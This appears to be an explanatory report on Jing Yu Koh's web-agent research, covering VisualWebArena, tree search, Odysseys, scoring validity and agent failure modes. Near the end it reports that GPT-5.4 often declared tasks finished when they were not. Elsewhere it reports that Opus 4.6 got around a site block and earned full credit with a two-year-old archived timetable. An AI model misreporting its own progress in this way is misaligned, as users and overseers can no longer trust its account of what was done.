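# Jing Yu Koh on what web agents can do, what could go wrong, and how to test them

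## Who is Jing Yu Koh, and what is a web agent?

Jing Yu Koh is a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who builds and tests web agents. A web agent is an AI model that carries out a person's request by reading web pages and acting on them, for example by clicking and typing. A web agent asked for the cheapest red Toyota on a classifieds site opens the site, searches the listings and returns a particular car. Some of Koh's recent work deals with computer-use agents, which operate a whole computer, including the browser, through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

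Koh won a graduate fellowship from the trading firm Jane Street in 2024. Jane Street's *Meet the 2024 Graduate Research Fellowship Award Recipients* described Koh as a PhD student in machine learning, advised by Daniel Fried and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, whose long-term goal was to build "multimodal language model agents that can automate any task on the computer". (A multimodal model handles images as well as text.) *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) still listed Carnegie Mellon as Koh's affiliation and acknowledged the same fellowship.

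### From pictures and text to web pages

Just before his work on agents, Koh worked on getting language models to handle images. At the start of 2023, most of the strong language models had learned from text alone and could neither take in an image nor produce one. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023) addressed this in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*. They took a language model with 6.7 billion parameters and an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and left both unchanged. They trained only three thin layers that translate between the two, plus one new vocabulary item that stands for an image, which took a day on a single graphics processor.

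The resulting model, FROMAGe, could read a conversation that mixed text with pictures and reply with text and pictures retrieved from a collection. It was good at using context. In one test, a model had to pick out the last picture of a five-picture story. Given all five captions, CLIP, a widely used model for matching images to text, ranked the right picture first 8.8% of the time. FROMAGe did so 13.2% of the time with the same captions, and 18.2% when it was also given the four earlier pictures. A follow-up, *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (May 2023), introduced a model that can generate new images, whereas FROMAGe could only retrieve existing ones.

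Web pages also mix text and pictures, which connects the two lines of research. Designers build computer interfaces for human eyes, but most tests of agents in 2023 used text. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) built *VisualWebArena* to fill that gap. It is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 910 tasks on three websites that the researchers host themselves: a classifieds site, a shop and a forum modelled on Reddit. If someone wants a green polo shirt, for example, the colour may be shown only in the product photo. In a quarter of the tasks, the request itself contains a picture, so the agent has to handle a mix of text and pictures, as FROMAGe did.

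The method changed, though. The agents in VisualWebArena are existing models, many of them commercial, which the researchers steer with written instructions and a few worked examples, without further training. Koh had moved from altering models to finding out what they can do with a browser.

### One task, step by step

In one VisualWebArena task, the agent gets a picture and must find the forum post that contains it, then block the post's author. Koh and colleagues describe a successful run by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time.

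The model starts with standing instructions: its role, the actions open to it and some rules, among them that it may issue only one action at a time. The instructions also point to a page of account names and passwords for the test sites, so that it can log in. At every round the surrounding software then supplies the current situation:

- the user's request
- a screenshot of the page
- a text list of the elements on the page that the agent can use, such as links, buttons and text boxes
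- the page's address and the open tabs
- the action the agent took last

The model reasons in writing and finishes with an action in a fixed format, such as "click" followed by the number of a button. The software carries out the action in the browser and captures the resulting page, and the next round begins. Each round is called a step, and the full record of observations and actions on a task is called a trajectory.

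The agent can take twelve possible actions. It can click on an element, hover over it, type into it or press a key combination. It can also open, switch and close tabs, go to an address, go back or forward, and scroll. The twelfth action, "stop", ends the task.

In the blocking task, the agent first searched for the right forum, but the search failed. It then went to the list of forums, chose the one for memes, found the offending image among the many on the page and blocked its author. Koh and colleagues found the run particularly compelling because the agent took no unnecessary actions. But they chose it as an illustration, and it is not typical, since the same agent completed only about one task in six.

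The model decides when to stop. Its instructions are to stop when it thinks it has achieved the objective, and to include the answer if the user asked a question. It gets no signal that it has succeeded, because scoring happens outside the loop. If it never stops, a cap on the number of steps ends the run. The benchmark also includes 46 impossible tasks, for which the right behaviour is to stop and explain why the task can't be done.

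### The same loop in symbols

Koh and colleagues write the set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters. The environment is E = (S, A, Ω, T), where:

- S is the set of states. A state is the full condition of the websites at one moment, including database entries that no page displays.
- A is the set of actions, here the twelve above.
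- Ω is the set of observations, meaning what the agent can receive: page content, addresses, open tabs.
- T: S × A → S is the transition function. Given a state and an action, it yields the next state.

At step t, the site is in state s_t and the agent receives an observation o_t, which reveals only part of that state. The agent takes an action a_t, which moves the site to state s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), and then receives o_{t+1}. In the blocking task, one of these transitions changes the author's status from unblocked to blocked.

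A separate reward function, R: S × A → {0, 1}, returns 1 at the final step if the outcome meets the objective and 0 otherwise. An agent that found the right post but failed to block its author would score 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Koh and colleagues left graded rewards for later work.

Two features of this model affect how agents behave. The first is that the agent has only a partial view. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, point out that most agents choose the next action from the current observation alone. (The VisualWebArena instructions add only the previous action.) Errors then compound from step to step, and an agent that has made a mistake cannot easily recover. Koh and colleagues addressed this by letting the agent try several actions, score the results and backtrack.

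The other feature is that T is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. Koh and colleagues hosted the VisualWebArena sites themselves partly to ensure this. On the live web, prices and page layouts change between visits, so the 2024 model is best read as a description of a controlled test environment. Koh and colleagues treat this difficulty as central in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, where the hidden state also includes files, background programs and login cookies, and where an agent often cannot look again at something it saw earlier in the task.

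### Three ways of showing a page to a model

The observation o_t can take several forms, and the choice affects what an agent can do. One is the accessibility tree, a simplified text description of a page, made for assistive software. Every element in the tree has an ID, so a model can write "click" and the ID. A model that reads only text can use the tree, but it leaves out the page's pictures.

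Researchers can work around this by having a second model write a caption for each image, but captions lose detail. In one VisualWebArena task, the user supplies a photo of the Pittsburgh skyline and asks for the forum of the city where it was taken. The captioning model produced "city skyline with many tall buildings", which was too vague for the agent relying on it to identify the forum. GPT-4V, working from the image, read the UPMC and PNC logos on the buildings and went to the Pittsburgh forum.

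A screenshot keeps such details but makes it harder for the model to specify which button to press, because it has to indicate where the button is. Koh and colleagues noted that many leading models of the time had not been explicitly trained to identify elements by their coordinates. The researchers therefore supplied the accessibility tree along with the screenshot, and the model had to match lines of the tree to parts of the picture.

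Set-of-Marks removes the need for that matching. Before the model receives the screenshot, a script draws a numbered box around every clickable element, and the model only has to output the element's number. Jianwei Yang and colleagues proposed the technique in 2023 for prompting GPT-4V, and Koh and colleagues adapted it to web pages.

With GPT-4 family models, the success rate (the share of tasks completed in full) was 7.25% from the tree alone, 12.75% with captions, 15.05% with the screenshot added and 16.37% with Set-of-Marks. Most of the gain came from giving the model some access to the images. Set-of-Marks added 12 completed tasks out of 910. It helped most on the forum, where small pictures are close together, but on the shopping site the success rate fell from 19.74% to 19.31%. Google's Gemini-Pro did slightly worse with the marks than without them, which Koh and colleagues explain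 by citing an earlier finding by Yang's group that only GPT-4V could use the numbers properly. The evidence for Set-of-Marks is therefore limited to one model and to crowded pages, and is much narrower than the evidence for letting agents see images.

By 2026 the loop was similar, but the input was simpler. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, each agent receives a screenshot of its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with a full desktop), then reasons and issues a mouse or keyboard action. Koh and colleagues added a manager model that divides a task among several of these agents and revises the plan as they report back.

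### The agent papers, and whose views they contain

Six of Koh's papers on agents bear on this report's questions. Three have already come up: VisualWebArena, the tree search paper (published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) and *Multi-Agent Computer Use*. The most recent benchmark, *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), consists of 200 long tasks on the live internet. The researchers built 90 of them from volunteers' real browsing histories, wrote 30 themselves and had a language model generate the other 80, which human reviewers then filtered.

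Koh had a smaller part in the other two. OmniACT, presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024, is an earlier benchmark for agents. Jang and colleagues class it as a static grounding benchmark, which tests whether a model can match an instruction to the right place on a fixed screen. The page never responds, so there is no loop of the kind described above. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, examines what happens when someone tries to manipulate an agent through the content it reads.

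| Paper | Date | Subject | Koh's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VisualWebArena* | January 2024 | Benchmark of web tasks that require vision | First of ten |
| OmniACT | 2024 | Static benchmark for desktop and web | Fourth |
| *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* | June 2024 | Attacks on agents | Third of six |
| *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* | July 2024 | Exploring and backtracking during a task | First of four |
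| *Odysseys* | April 2026 | Benchmark of long tasks on live websites | Joint first of four, with Lawrence Keunho Jang |
| *Multi-Agent Computer Use* | June 2026 | Several agents working in parallel under a manager | First of three |

All six papers have co-authors, which limits what anyone can attribute to Koh personally. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so the four papers Koh led or co-led are good evidence of what Koh has worked on and was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of who first held a given opinion. Fried and Salakhutdinov, the two advisers, also signed all four, so a view that recurs from 2024 to 2026 could have started with either of them. Claims from these papers should therefore be attributed to "Koh and co-authors", with more caution for OmniACT and the robustness study, which list Koh later among the authors.

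Jane Street attributes the aim of automating any task on a computer to Koh alone, but the wording is the firm's. The profile gives no date for reaching the goal.

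## What do Koh and co-authors think a good test of web agents requires?

In 2024, Koh and co-authors wanted to test agents on websites the researchers controlled and score them with a program, so that every agent would face the same test. By 2026, they wanted much longer tasks, based on real people's browsing goals and carried out on the live internet, with a language model checking each part of the work. The later design fixes some weaknesses of the earlier one but loses some of its strengths.

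### 2024: websites under the researchers' control

Koh and colleagues hosted the VisualWebArena sites themselves for "reproducibility, realism, and determinism". Reproducibility means another team can run the same test. The realism comes from the sites' content. The classifieds site has 65,955 listings, the forum has 31,464 posts and the shop uses product data from Amazon.

The shop and the forum come from *WebArena* (2023), an earlier benchmark whose tasks don't need vision. *WebArena* also argues for self-hosting, because live sites show agents CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and change their content and settings, which makes it hard to compare systems fairly over time.

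Six graduate students wrote 314 templates, such as a request to find an item within a given price range, and filled in the blanks to make 910 tasks. Each template produced about three tasks, so the benchmark is less varied than 910 separately written tasks would be.

The students designed every task to require vision, so that an agent couldn't do well while ignoring the pictures. The easiest tasks involve recognising a colour or a cat, and the hardest involve reading small print or comparing several images. Even so, GPT-4 completed some of the tasks from text alone.

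The 46 impossible tasks test whether an agent gives up when it should, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the agent's reason for stopping with the expected one. People can do most of the other tasks. Seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230.

### Scoring a wish list

The students also wrote a scoring function for each task, using a small set of building blocks. If a task requires the agent to report a fact, the function compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the answer must match exactly, include certain words or leave certain words out. For open-ended answers, GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the two answers mean the same thing, and a "partially correct" answer scores 0.

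Tasks that change something on a site need a different check. In one, the user supplies a picture and writes: "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." The man is wearing a green polo shirt. Once the agent has stopped, the scoring works like this:

1. The program opens the wish list page.
2. A locator, a short piece of code that picks out one kind of element, finds the product photo.
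3. The program sends the photo to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, and asks "Is this a polo shirt?"
4. It then asks "Is this shirt green?"
5. The agent scores 1 if both answers are yes, and 0 otherwise.

Koh and colleagues used questions of this kind because many products can satisfy an open-ended request and nobody could list them all. The check examines the site and ignores the agent's account of what it did, so an agent can't pass by claiming success. But any photo that BLIP-2 identifies as a green polo shirt will pass, even if the shirt looks little like the man's. This is still execution-based evaluation, meaning a program checks the result, but the program relies on a model for the decisive judgement.

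### 2026: real browsing goals on the live web

Two years later, Jang and colleagues thought that most benchmarks had become too short and too easy for the strongest models. They based Odysseys on what people actually do online. They recruited 248 participants in the US and UK, who installed an application that sorted their Chrome history into "journeys", groups of related page visits. The participants labelled 2,380 journeys, each with the request they would have given to an AI tool.

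Most of these were unusable. A language model judged 71.8% of the labels inaccurate. For example, someone had written "find a good laptop" when the history showed a single product page. The researchers then reviewed every journey by hand, corrected labels and dropped journeys that were infeasible or needed a login, which left 696. Excluding logins leaves out much of what people do online, such as email and banking.

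The surviving journeys were short, so the researchers had to lengthen them:

- **Chained tasks (90).** Software grouped related journeys. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose several from a menu of 12 to 24, arranged them so that later steps built on earlier ones, and wrote the request and the marking scheme.
- **Expanded tasks (80).** GPT-5.4 turned single journeys into bigger projects. Looking up a price at one New York bagel shop, for instance, could become a comparison of several shops. This produced 567 candidates, from which reviewers kept 80.
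- **Hand-written tasks (30).** The researchers based these on their own queries.

A model then rewrote the tasks as conversational messages that name particular sites and ask for visible results, such as tabs left open. One user wants a Brussels sprouts recipe, a light green Dutch oven and a video about dishwasher installation, each open in its own tab. The requests average 272 words, and much of the detail helps the grader, which can only check what appears in the record of the run. The wording is therefore less realistic than the goals.

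### Grading a long task in pieces

Hand-written scoring programs don't suit long tasks on live sites. The usual alternative is a model judge that reads the whole trajectory and returns a single pass or fail. Jang and colleagues found this inadequate for long tasks, arguing that its verdicts become less reliable as tasks grow more complex and runs get longer. A single verdict also doesn't show partial progress.

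They therefore split every task into rubrics, each a requirement that a judge can check separately. There are 1,225 rubrics, or about six per task. For each rubric, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives the agent's actions and screenshots and decides whether the agent met the requirement. The averaged score is the share of rubrics satisfied. The perfect score is 1 if the agent satisfied all of them and 0 otherwise.

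To test this method, human annotators rated the rubrics for 120 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judge and the humans agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each gave a "pass". κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

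The perfect score had a κ of 0.849, compared with 0.788 for individual rubrics and 0.508 for the whole-trajectory judge. The perfect score matched the human verdict on 92.6% of runs, and the whole-trajectory judge did so on 75.2%. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement in both cases, so the whole-trajectory judge was only about halfway between chance and full agreement. It was mostly too strict, recognising 69.6% of the successful runs, compared with 97.0% for the perfect score.

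The gap is large, but the comparison is probably biased towards rubrics. The annotators rated each run rubric by rubric, so they presumably based their overall verdict on requirements that the whole-trajectory judge was never given. That judge comes from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025). It works out the key requirements itself, selects the relevant screenshots and then gives one verdict. On that paper's own, shorter tasks, it agreed with humans about 85% of the time. Longer runs, the different judging model and the unseen rubrics may each explain part of the drop to 75%.

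The annotators also rated only Opus 4.6, which takes one action per step and so leaves a detailed visual record. GPT-5.4 averages 2.03 actions per step and sometimes takes up to 24 at once, so the judge has fewer screenshots to work from. The agreement figures may not hold for GPT-5.4's runs.

Another concern is that the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks after it had helped write 170 of them. Its own phrasing might be easier for it to follow. Opus 4.6 still scored higher, but GPT-5.4 could have had an advantage too small to put it ahead. The choice of judge is less worrying because none of the tested agents used a Google model.

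### What trajectory efficiency measures

A 100-step run by Opus 4.6 takes about 30 minutes and costs about $2.50. Jang and colleagues wanted a measure that would penalise an agent for being slow, and proposed trajectory efficiency:

Trajectory efficiency = (1/N) Σ s_i / n_i

N is the number of tasks, s_i is the share of rubrics satisfied on task i, and n_i is the number of steps taken. An agent that satisfies 7 of 8 rubrics in 81 steps scores 0.875 / 81, or about 1.08%, on that task.

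The best average was 1.15%, which Jang and colleagues cite as evidence that agents need to become more efficient. But a score of 100% isn't achievable, because an agent would have to complete every task in a single step. A flawless run scores 2% if it takes 50 steps and 1% if it takes 100. Jang and colleagues say they don't know the minimum number of steps for each task, so nobody can say how far 1.15% is from the best possible score.

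| Model | Averaged rubric score | Steps per task | Trajectory efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 80.4 | 0.79% |

GPT-5.4-mini scores higher than Opus 4.6 on trajectory efficiency even though it satisfied far fewer rubrics. The formula can reward an agent for quitting early. An agent that satisfies one of eight rubrics in five steps and then stops scores 2.5%, which is more than an agent that satisfies all eight in 50 steps. Trajectory efficiency is therefore only useful alongside the rubric score.

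It also depends on what counts as a step. In Odysseys a step is one call to the model, however many actions the model returns. GPT-5.4's 64 calls per task contain roughly 130 actions, compared with 81 for Opus 4.6, so counting actions would probably put Opus 4.6 ahead. Counting calls makes some sense if the concern is the user's wait, because each call takes time. Measuring the time directly would be simpler, although it would also depend on server speed.

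### Do self-hosted sites repeat exactly?

Repeatability is the main argument for VisualWebArena's design, and recent evidence weakens it. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran agents on the classifieds site with identical settings and the model's random sampling turned off, and 12.1% to 14.3% of task outcomes changed. Likely causes include the ID numbers in the accessibility tree, which the browser reassigns each time, and the remote servers that ran their largest model.

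The sites didn't always start in the same state either. Forum subscriptions carried over from one task to the next, and six runs got credit for something an earlier run had done. Wei and colleagues also found a task that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Its scoring function checked that three forums were absent from a sidebar, but not for the subscription the user had asked for.

This matters most for small differences between agents. Wei and colleagues estimate that on their set of 224 classifieds tasks, a rerun alone could plausibly produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points. If the same share of outcomes changed across all 910 tasks, that limit would be about 2 points, which is still larger than the 1.3-point gain from Set-of-Marks in 2024. Self-hosting keeps the sites from changing over the years, but researchers still need to run each agent several times.

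### How often is the scoring wrong?

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates two things a benchmark has to get right. Task validity means an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the score correctly reflects whether the agent succeeded. Program-based scoring has a clear problem with outcome validity.

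The best evidence comes from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), in which experts reviewed 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. The official scoring rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o's success rate was 35.9% according to the experts and 17.4% according to the rules. Some errors were trivial. For example, a WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rules rejected a correct answer because the agent gave it in a full sentence.

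Errors like these matter more because they affect some agents more than others. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model, score level under the rules, but GPT-4o scores 14 points higher when experts judge.

Replacing the rules with a model judge created the opposite problem. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. One judge passed an agent that had only put a box of cereal in the cart when the user had asked it to buy the cereal. These 2025 judges gave verdicts on whole runs, so the result supports Jang and colleagues' decision to check requirements separately, but it doesn't show that their own judge is accurate.

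*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, a later audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The figure was 3 out of 23 for VisualWebArena and 5 out of 23 for WebArena. These results are compatible with Lù and colleagues' finding, which looks less favourable to the rules because it gives errors as a share of real successes. Those are much rarer than recorded failures. The two studies also overlap, since Dong and colleagues took their web runs from the *AgentRewardBench* collection. The rates for individual benchmarks are rough because each had so few runs, and the audit can't detect undeserved passes because it covered only failures.

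Human review can fix some of this. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers recheck every failed run and overturn the verdict only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements. They give more weight to the state of the site than to the agent's own account. This safeguard is sensible, but it brings back the human labour that automatic scoring was supposed to save.

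### The price of using live sites

Xue and colleagues argue for testing agents on live sites instead of sandboxes. Live sites expose agents to far more variety, and researchers don't have to build replicas, which is hard to do in full for a modern website. The main drawback is that tasks go out of date. When Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on real sites, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions.

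Odysseys will also age, so agents tested a year apart will face somewhat different tests. For the 80 expanded tasks, Jang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to prefer wording such as "for a future trip", which helps avoid expired dates, but sites can still close or change their layout.

Live sites also block agents. Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, another live-web benchmark, were due to broken tasks, with problems such as dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. The Odysseys judge is instructed to fail a rubric if a block prevented the agent from satisfying it. That is reasonable from the user's point of view, because the work didn't get done, but it means the score partly depends on which sites allow bots.

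In one Odysseys run, an agent arguably scored too high after getting around a block. The user wanted the next three classes at a yoga studio in Fresno, but the studio's site blocked access. The agent, Opus 4.6, opened a copy from June 2024 in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and scored 100%. Jang and colleagues present this as a sign of sophistication. It was resourceful, but a timetable almost two years old doesn't show which classes come next. Rubrics make it easier to check whether an agent found a timetable, but someone still has to specify that the timetable must be current.

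### Other attempts to get both

In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that no existing benchmark is realistic, reproducible and cheap to extend all at once. They have AI agents generate whole websites, including the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays that VisualWebArena lacks. Another agent then follows the planned solution in a real browser and rejects any task it can't complete. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. This makes new tasks cheap and repeatable, but the pipeline invents both the sites and the goals, so Odysseys is more likely to reflect what people want from the web.

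Other groups have built better replicas. *REAL*, from 2025, copies 11 widely used websites and combines the two scoring methods. A program checks tasks that change something on a site, and a model uses rubrics to judge tasks where the agent must find information. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, from 2026, connects simulated email, shopping and other services in one network, so tasks can cross several sites, as they do in Odysseys. Researchers can also inspect the underlying data and reset everything exactly, which addresses the problem of leftover subscriptions that Wei and colleagues found.

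The choice between real and simulated sites also depends on the task. *WebChoreArena* (2025) favours real sites for general navigation but uses simulated ones for collecting large amounts of information, because product listings and review counts change too often for a task to have a fixed answer. By the same reasoning, VisualWebArena is better for comparing two versions of an agent, provided that researchers repeat the runs and check the failures. Odysseys is better for estimating how much of a long request an agent can complete on the current web.

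## How fast are web agents improving, and where do they fail?

At the start of 2024, the best agent that Koh and co-authors tested completed about one in six VisualWebArena tasks. By 2026, the strongest models had surpassed people on some benchmarks of short computer tasks but still left many longer requests unfinished. Better models and better ways of running them both contributed to the progress.

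### The 2024 results

| Agent on VisualWebArena | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only | 7.25% |
| GPT-4 with image captions | 12.75% |
| GPT-4V with Set-of-Marks | 16.37% |
| GPT-4o with Set-of-Marks | 19.78% |
| College students | 88.7% |

Koh and colleagues added GPT-4o a few months after the other models, and it completed 31 more tasks than GPT-4V. Openly available models improved faster, from a much lower base. Given image captions, Meta's Llama-2-70B completed 0.66% of the tasks, and Llama-3-70B, a newer model of the same size, completed 9.78%.

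Scoring errors explain only a small part of the gap between agents and people, since GPT-4o succeeded in little more than a third of its runs even when experts judged them. Agents also failed at short tasks. GPT-4V with Set-of-Marks succeeded on 25.8% of tasks that take a person three actions or fewer.

### How the 2024 agents failed

Some agents abandoned or undid correct work. One user asked for a banana-themed item, and the GPT-4V agent put the right one in the cart and began to check out. It then stopped, reasoning that the item didn't fit the request. In a similar case, GPT-4 added a poster to a wish list because it assumed the picture showed waves, then removed it because the wish list page didn't mention waves.

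Some agents also gave up too early. One task was to order a six-pack of green chocolate bars and leave a review whose star rating depended on the shipping cost. The GPT-4V agent planned this correctly and found the product, but the "add to cart" button was just below the visible part of the page, and the agent quit instead of scrolling down.

Agents also got stuck in loops. When the task was to compare two makeup palettes in two tabs, the GPT-4V agent spent most of the run switching between the tabs. Another task was to add South Korea's country code to the phone number in the user's profile. The agent typed the corrected number without deleting the old one, tried to fix this by typing the number again, and kept doing so until it ran out of steps.

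Koh and colleagues thought better tracking of past states would help with the loops. It seems less likely to help with misreading. One task, for example, was to add the red product in the second row to the cart. The GPT-4V agents picked a blue tablecloth from the row above, found no way to order it in red, and quit. None of the tested agents completed this task.

### Tree search

Koh and colleagues designed tree search to help agents recover from wrong turns, and it needs no extra training of the underlying model. The procedure is:

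1. The model suggests a next action 20 times, and the software keeps the five most common suggestions.
2. The pages that these actions lead to join a queue. Each starts with the score of the page it came from.
3. The software takes the page with the highest score from the queue, and a value function gives it a score of its own.
4. If that score reaches a set threshold, the search ends. Otherwise the model suggests actions from this page, and the process repeats.
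5. If the next page in the queue is on a different branch, the software backtracks. It resets the site and replays the actions that lead to that page.
6. The search also ends once the software has scored 20 pages. The agent then follows the path to the best page found.

The value function estimates how close a page is to completing the task. GPT-4o receives the request, the screenshots so far and the previous actions, and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1), is on the way to success (0.5) or is failing (0). The score v is the average of 20 such judgements:

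v = (1/20) Σ r_k, where each r_k is 0, 0.5 or 1

In one VisualWebArena task, the user wants two types of canned fruit from the same brand on a comparison list. Without search, the GPT-4o agent added the first can, went back to the homepage and got lost. The tree below shows how search can avoid this. The scores are invented, the threshold is 0.90, and the software keeps two actions per page instead of five.

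```
Product page                               0.30
├─ Add the first can to the list           0.50
│  ├─ Go to the homepage                   0.20
│  └─ Search for the brand                 0.60
│     ├─ Add the second can to the list    0.95  (search ends)
│     └─ Open another brand's page         not scored
└─ Go to the homepage                      not scored
```

Adding the first can raises the score to 0.50, and the two possible next pages join the queue with that score. The homepage scores only 0.20, so anything beyond it goes to the back of the queue. The brand search is still in the queue at 0.50, so the software resets the site, adds the first can again and runs the search, which scores 0.60. Adding the second can from there scores 0.95, and the agent commits to that path.

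Search raised GPT-4o's success rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%, a relative gain of 39.7%. On WebArena, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%, a relative gain of 28.0%. In each comparison, the agents with and without search could take at most five actions. The search agent also beat an ordinary GPT-4o agent allowed up to 30 actions, which scored 19.8% on VisualWebArena.

Llama-3-70B gained even more on VisualWebArena, from 7.6% to 16.7%. But GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored the pages for it, which probably explains some of the gain.

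Koh and colleagues tested searches of different sizes on 200 of the tasks. The success rate was 24.5% without search, 32.0% when the software could score up to five pages at each step, and 37.0% with up to 20. More than half of the gain came from the first five pages. Averaging many judgements per page also helped, since using a single judgement gave a success rate of only 28.5%.

When the researchers replaced the value function with the benchmark's own scoring program, which always identifies success as the benchmark defines it, the success rate reached only 43.5%. One reason may be that five actions weren't enough for the longer tasks. Another is that the scoring program gives no credit for partial progress, so it couldn't guide the search before a task was complete.

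The main drawback of search is that it is slow. A search that scores 20 pages at each step can require up to 20 times as many model calls as an ordinary agent, and to backtrack, the agent must reset the site and repeat its earlier actions. This is practical on a test site, but many live sites can't be reset, and some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo.

### Longer tasks in 2026

Jang and colleagues gave each agent up to 100 steps per task on the much longer requests in Odysseys. The table shows the perfect rate, the share of tasks with a perfect score.

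| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The step limit accounted for much of Opus 4.6's poor performance on hard tasks. When Jang and colleagues gave it up to 200 steps, its perfect rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, and on a subset of 76 hard tasks it rose from about 10% to 64.5%.

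This seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that performance plateaus as the step limit increases. Jang and colleagues repeat that conclusion on the project's website, next to a chart that ends at 100 steps. Opus 4.6 did not plateau up to 200 steps. Its perfect rate rose by 6 points between steps 100 and 120 and by 9.5 points between steps 180 and 200.

The conclusion does fit Qwen3.5-9B, a small openly available model. It had completed one of the 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200. Extra steps helped a capable agent finish work that was going well, but didn't help one that kept switching between tabs without making progress.

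### How the 2026 agents failed

Opus 4.6 most often failed by researching for so long that it ran out of steps before it had written the document the user wanted. This accounted for 6 of the 12 runs in which it satisfied no rubrics.

GPT-5.4 tended to stop too soon. In 4 of its 7 zero-score runs, it wrote a long plan that correctly identified the pages to visit, then ended the task after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

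Both models scored zero on all the requests with 10 to 30 parallel parts. One user wanted a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, a hotel and a local restaurant at each. The agents often spent the whole run on the first stage, such as collecting schedules, and never reached the flights or hotels.

Doubling the step limit didn't remove these problems. In one 200-step run, Opus 4.6 was planning a birthday weekend in New York. It spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May and never produced the summary. In another, it opened seven or eight pages on clinical trials, then switched to collecting the data with a script. The document stayed empty, and the run scored zero. Jang and colleagues estimate that Opus 4.6 would fail at least 14% of the tasks however many steps it had.

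The 2024 agents failed to scroll to a button or clear a text box. Encouragingly, the newer agents mostly operated the websites competently, though they divided their effort poorly. But GPT-5.4's tendency to stop after a good plan closely resembles the chocolate bar failure.

### Two versions of Odysseys

An earlier draft by Jang and colleagues had 120 tasks, and the final version added 80. Opus 4.6 had the best score on both versions. Its score fell from 52.9% to 44.5%, but the added tasks were all hard, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

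Besides the new tasks, the runs, the rubrics or the grading must have changed between the draft and the final version, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A score of 52.9% on the draft is about 63 completed tasks. In the final version, Opus 4.6 completed 77 of the easy and medium tasks alone, and both versions have the same number of those. GPT-5.4 Mini instead fell from about 32 completed tasks to 21, although the benchmark had grown.

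The failure counts, such as 6 of 12 and 4 of 7, are identical in both versions. They probably describe the 120-task set, and the same failures may be more common among the 80 hard tasks that came later.

### Getting more from the same models

Later work raised scores on Odysseys without a stronger model. In the standard set-up, GPT-5.4 receives a screenshot and chooses where to click or type. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, instead gave it a terminal (a text window for typing commands) and let it control the browser by writing programs. This raised its perfect rate from 33.5% to 60.1%, still with a limit of 100 steps.

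One step can now run a program that fills in an entire form, so an agent can do more in 100 steps than before. Lu and colleagues also found that the model often declared a task finished when it wasn't, so they made it rerun its final program from scratch and pass its own review of the logs and screenshots before it could stop. That check may have helped keep GPT-5.4 from stopping too early, but the published comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of writing code.

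Jang and colleagues suggested using several agents for tasks with many parallel parts. Koh and colleagues tested this two months later. Their manager model draws up a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, then assigns up to four agents to the subtasks that are ready.

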